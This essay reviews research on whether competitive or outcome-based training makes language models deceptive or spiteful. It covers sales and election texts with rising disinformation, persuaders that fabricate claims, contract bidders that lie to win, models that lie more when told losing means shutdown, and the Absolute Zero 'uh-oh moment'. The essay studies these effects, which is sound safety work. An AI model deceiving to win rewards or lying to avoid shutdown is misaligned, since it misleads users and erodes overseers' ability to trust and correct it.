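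The Cooperative AI Foundation's report *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) compares competitive training to human evolution, which plausibly favoured traits such as vengefulness, dishonesty and spite. Competitive training could favour them too, for example when agents have opposed objectives or when developers select agents by how they perform relative to others. An agent rewarded for its lead over another agent can gain from spite. If it gives up 1 point to make the other lose 3, its lead grows by 2, whereas an agent rewarded only for its own score would lose 1.

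Training against an opponent may change how a model behaves elsewhere, according to the report. But it is still largely unknown whether agents trained on relative performance are more prone to conflict than agents trained on absolute performance, and whether such effects survive later fine-tuning or appear in unfamiliar tasks.

Researchers already train language models against opponents. In *Breaking the Impasse* (2026), two agents play conversation games in which each has private information and a private goal. The winner typically gets +1 and the loser −1.

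A model trained against an opponent may carry its skill over to other tasks without becoming hostile. *MARSHAL* (2025) trained a model on tic-tac-toe, a zero-sum game, and found that it also got better at a small version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game. A habit of working against the other player would have hurt its Hanabi score. However, tic-tac-toe has no hidden information, so the model had nothing to conceal during training.

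It is also hard to show that behaviour learned in games generalises. Tennant and colleagues rewarded language models for moral choices in simple games and found that the models behaved similarly in related games. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that the training and test games were too alike for this to prove much. The same objection would apply to a model that learned to exploit opponents in one game and then did so in another.

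The effects of narrow training can spread to other behavior, though. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) found that mixing as little as 1% of misaligned examples into ordinary training data was enough to make models dishonest. Those models had no opponent, but a contest might also supply bad examples if deceptive moves win.

### Selling to a simulated audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches, campaign speeches and social media posts. Each text was based on a real product description, candidate biography or news article, and the models were instructed to stay faithful to it. The model wrote two versions of each text, and 20 readers simulated by GPT-4o-mini, each with a short biography, chose the version they preferred.

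In the simpler training method, the model learned to imitate the version most readers chose and the reasoning that produced it. In the other method, text feedback, it also learned to predict the readers' comments. After training with text feedback, the Qwen model beat its untrained version in 50.5% of comparisons for sales, 53.0% for elections and 57.5% for social media, and Llama did so in 55.9%, 54.9% and 52.4%. People also preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches, in 520 of 925 choices.

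GPT-4o checked the texts for problems. The table shows the share it flagged before training and after training with text feedback:

| | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Populist language in speeches | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Disinformation in speeches | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Encouragement of unsafe acts in posts | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |
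| Disinformation in posts | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Nine of the ten figures rose, but most of the changes were small. El and Zou report a 39.6% rise in Qwen's misrepresentation, from 9 pitches in 1,024 to about 13. "Disinformation" here means any number or quantitative claim that the source did not contain. In one example, a post gave a bombing's death toll as 80 when the article said at least 78.

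Winning and deceiving were also only weakly linked. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but sold only slightly better, and Llama's posts won more often but contained less disinformation. The paper's abstract makes the link look stronger than it was because it pairs some gains with increases in deception from different training runs. For example, it pairs a 4.9% gain in vote share from Llama with a 22.3% rise in disinformation from Qwen.

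El and Zou repeated the experiment with readers described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The models' win rates rose at least as much as before on average in sales and elections, and about as much on social media. Misrepresentation and populism rose again, but disinformation in speeches did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly.

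### Approval without a rival

The same model wrote both versions in each of El and Zou's comparisons, although they describe their models as competing. The model wrote each version without seeing the other, and its instructions mentioned no competitor. As with ArenaRL's ranked attempts, a version could win only by appealing more to the judges.

Researchers could test whether the comparison mattered by having readers rate one pitch at a time and training the model on the highest-rated ones. If false claims rose just as much, the cause would be the pursuit of approval rather than competition with a rival. El and Zou did not run this test. Their simulated readers also could not check claims, so they did not penalise false ones. El and Zou suggest that real users might penalise fabrications because they can draw on outside knowledge.

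*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) comes closer to separating the effects of approval from those of rivalry. It trained models to change the beliefs of another model, the receiver, with no second persuader competing, and rewarded them only for the outcome. On a test set named after the Old Bailey, a London criminal court, the persuader went from about one fabricated claim per game before training to more than six after 100 steps of training with a stubborn receiver. It also fabricated claims in environments outside the training domain, which is the kind of carry-over people worry about.

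Resistance from the receiver made the persuader use false information more often. After 100 steps, the rate was 0.73 with a neutral receiver and nearly 1.0 with a stubborn one. A contest might encourage deception in the same way, because opponents also resist. But a stubborn receiver isn't necessarily an opponent, since it may gain nothing when the persuader fails.

### Bidders that rewrite their own instructions

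Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Deception*, tested whether agents become more deceptive when they revise their own strategies to win.

In each session, two language models bid for a client's contract. Each has a profile of its true skills, costs and deadlines that the client cannot see. In one of the 50 scenarios, the client has $5,000 and 14 days. One bidder charges $3,500 but needs 21 days, and the other needs only 10 days but charges at least $6,500. Neither can meet both the budget and the deadline, so the scenario itself gives them a reason to lie.

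After a session, a bidder reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own text instructions to do better, which it did only once. Its weights stayed the same, so any change in its behaviour would disappear if somebody deleted the new instructions.

The researchers tested six models without giving them permission to deceive. The rewrite raised their win rates from 2–10% to 20–48%. It also raised the share of turns containing a false claim by 12 to 20 percentage points, to 78% for GPT-5. The models were already deceiving before the rewrite, making at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of sessions.

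The rival may not have mattered much either. Before the rewrite, no model won more than 10% of sessions as first bidder or 4% as second, so the client must have turned both bidders down most of the time. A bidder could therefore win many more contracts by convincing the client, without taking any from its rival, and it would have had much the same reason to lie if it had been the only bidder.

Ying and colleagues conclude that deception wins because it transfers better than honesty. They compared the strategies on ten scenarios with three models, all explicitly permitted to deceive. Bidders whose guidance told them not to lie also did well, and Gemini won every time. But Gemini and Kimi averaged more than five false claims per session under this guidance, compared with about 3.7 without any guidance. Ying and colleagues interpret the higher number as more intense rhetoric, but define the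 measure as a count of deceptive claims. The comparison therefore shows little about how an honest bidder would do.

They also took strategies developed in one scenario and tried them in nine others. Gemini and Qwen won all nine with guidance to deceive, while Qwen won 67% with guidance to be honest. All nine scenarios were still bids for a contract, so this doesn't show that the models would deceive anyone outside the bidding game.

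Selection for success can affect different models differently. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes an experiment in which language models played a repeated social dilemma and later generations could inherit successful strategies. Groups of Claude models kept cooperating about 80% to 90% of the time, while cooperation among GPT-4 models started at around 70% and declined.

### Telling a model that it can lose

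A contest that exists only in the instructions seems to have little effect. In *Lying to Win*, Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues (2026) had three models play a version of Twenty Questions in which the model secretly chose an object from a short list and answered questions about it. The researchers then made several copies of the conversation and asked about a different object in each, such as "Is your selected object a fork?" A model that answered no in every copy had lied, since it must have chosen one of the objects.

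| | No stakes | Told that a "yes" loses the game | Also told that losing means shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 1.28% | 26.72% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 0.32% | 42.00% |

The user's aim was the same in the last two conditions and only the stakes for the model changed, so a sharper conflict did not cause the jump in lying. But Marioriyad and colleagues did not train the models, and they also told the models that denying every object would make the game invalid. A model that hardly reacts to one sentence about losing might still change after thousands of games in which lying earned a reward.

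### The "uh-oh moment"

Absolute Zero, which trains one model to write and solve code puzzles, produced a much-quoted example of worrying reasoning that Zhao and colleagues call the "uh-oh moment". At step 132 of training, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model planned a new puzzle around a "ludicrous and convoluted" function whose output would be very hard to work out. It wrote that the aim was "to outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans".

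Much of this language comes from the instructions. The model is told that the task is an I.Q. test, that its program should demand deep reasoning, and that a "test subject" will have to work out the output. Difficulty and creativity are also among the criteria. A model could produce such a passage by exaggerating these instructions, without any training against an opponent.

Zhao and colleagues mention several worrying passages from the Llama model, but one printed example cannot show whether training made them more common. To find out, researchers could give the model the same instructions thousands of times before and after training and compare how often it writes something similar. They would also need to check whether such language appears when the model works on tasks other than writing puzzles.

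The reward rule is a more concrete reason for concern. In one type of task, the proposer writes a message to help the solver, but on all except the hardest tasks the proposer gets a higher reward if the solver does worse. A slightly misleading message could therefore increase the proposer's reward, and the Python interpreter cannot check whether a message is helpful.

### The missing comparison

No published experiment seems to have trained the same model under zero-sum and shared payoffs and then tested its honesty or cooperation elsewhere. Liao and colleagues changed only the payoffs in their negotiation game, but they measured how well the models negotiated, not how they behaved in other settings.

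*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) comes close to testing this. It optimised models either for one agent's own payoff or for the welfare of the group. In two games about shared resources, groups using a Qwen model never succeeded before they were optimised for welfare, and usually did afterwards. But pursuing one's own payoff differs from opposing someone else's, and the paper used different sets of games for the two objectives.

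*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) fine-tuned one copy of GPT-4o to be self-interested and another to be moral. It then tested both in several games, including the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split some money and both get nothing if the other refuses. Even the self-interested copy proposed equal splits. But both copies learned from prepared examples rather than by playing against an opponent.

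A direct test could train separate copies of one model on the same negotiation game, with opposed, mixed or shared payoffs. Another copy would be trained to persuade a listener that does not learn. All the copies would need the same amount of training and similar success rates, so that difficulty did not vary with the payoffs. Researchers could run each version with and without private information, and repeat it several times to see how much results vary by chance.

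The tests afterwards should look nothing like the negotiation. For example, the model could report on its own work to a user when a false report would look better, or choose whether to give up one point to make a stranger lose three. If only the copies with opposed payoffs became less honest or more spiteful, rivalry would be the likely cause. If the copy with the fixed listener changed just as much, the reward for persuasion would be enough to explain the change.

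### Where a rule would draw the line

Until someone runs such a test, a developer who wants to avoid the risk has to guess which feature of training carries it. The candidates lead to very different rules:

| Feature to avoid | Chess self-play | Poker self-play | Absolute Zero | Training on readers' choices | Maths with a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed payoffs | banned | banned | partly banned | unclear | allowed |
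| Hidden information | allowed | banned | banned | banned | allowed |
| Another party whose responses matter | banned | banned | banned | banned | allowed |
| Reward for the outcome only | banned | banned | banned | banned | banned |

A rule against opposed payoffs would ban chess self-play, even though both players see the whole board and the game involves no false statements. It would affect Absolute Zero only on the easier tasks. It would cover El and Zou's training only if two texts by the same model counted as rivals.

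A rule against hidden information would allow chess but ban the cooperative card game Hanabi, where a misleading hint hurts both players. Concealing information helps a player only when somebody gains from another's mistake, so hidden information is probably a problem mainly when the parties' interests conflict. A ban on modelling another party would be even broader, since it would also cover a tutor predicting what a pupil will find difficult. A ban on rewards based only on outcomes would rule out most reinforcement learning on maths and code.

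The persuasion and bidding results suggest a narrower rule against training in which misleading someone can raise the reward and nothing reliably detects it. This rule would cover poker, El and Zou's training and the messages in Absolute Zero, but not chess or maths with a sound verifier. It could also allow debate between two models with opposed payoffs if the judge can tell when one exposes the other's false claims. In the bidding game, most bidders still made false claims in at least 80% of sessions although they could question each other, perhaps because neither could see the other's true profile.

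The same rule would cover a chatbot trained on ratings from users who cannot check its answers, which has no opponent at all.
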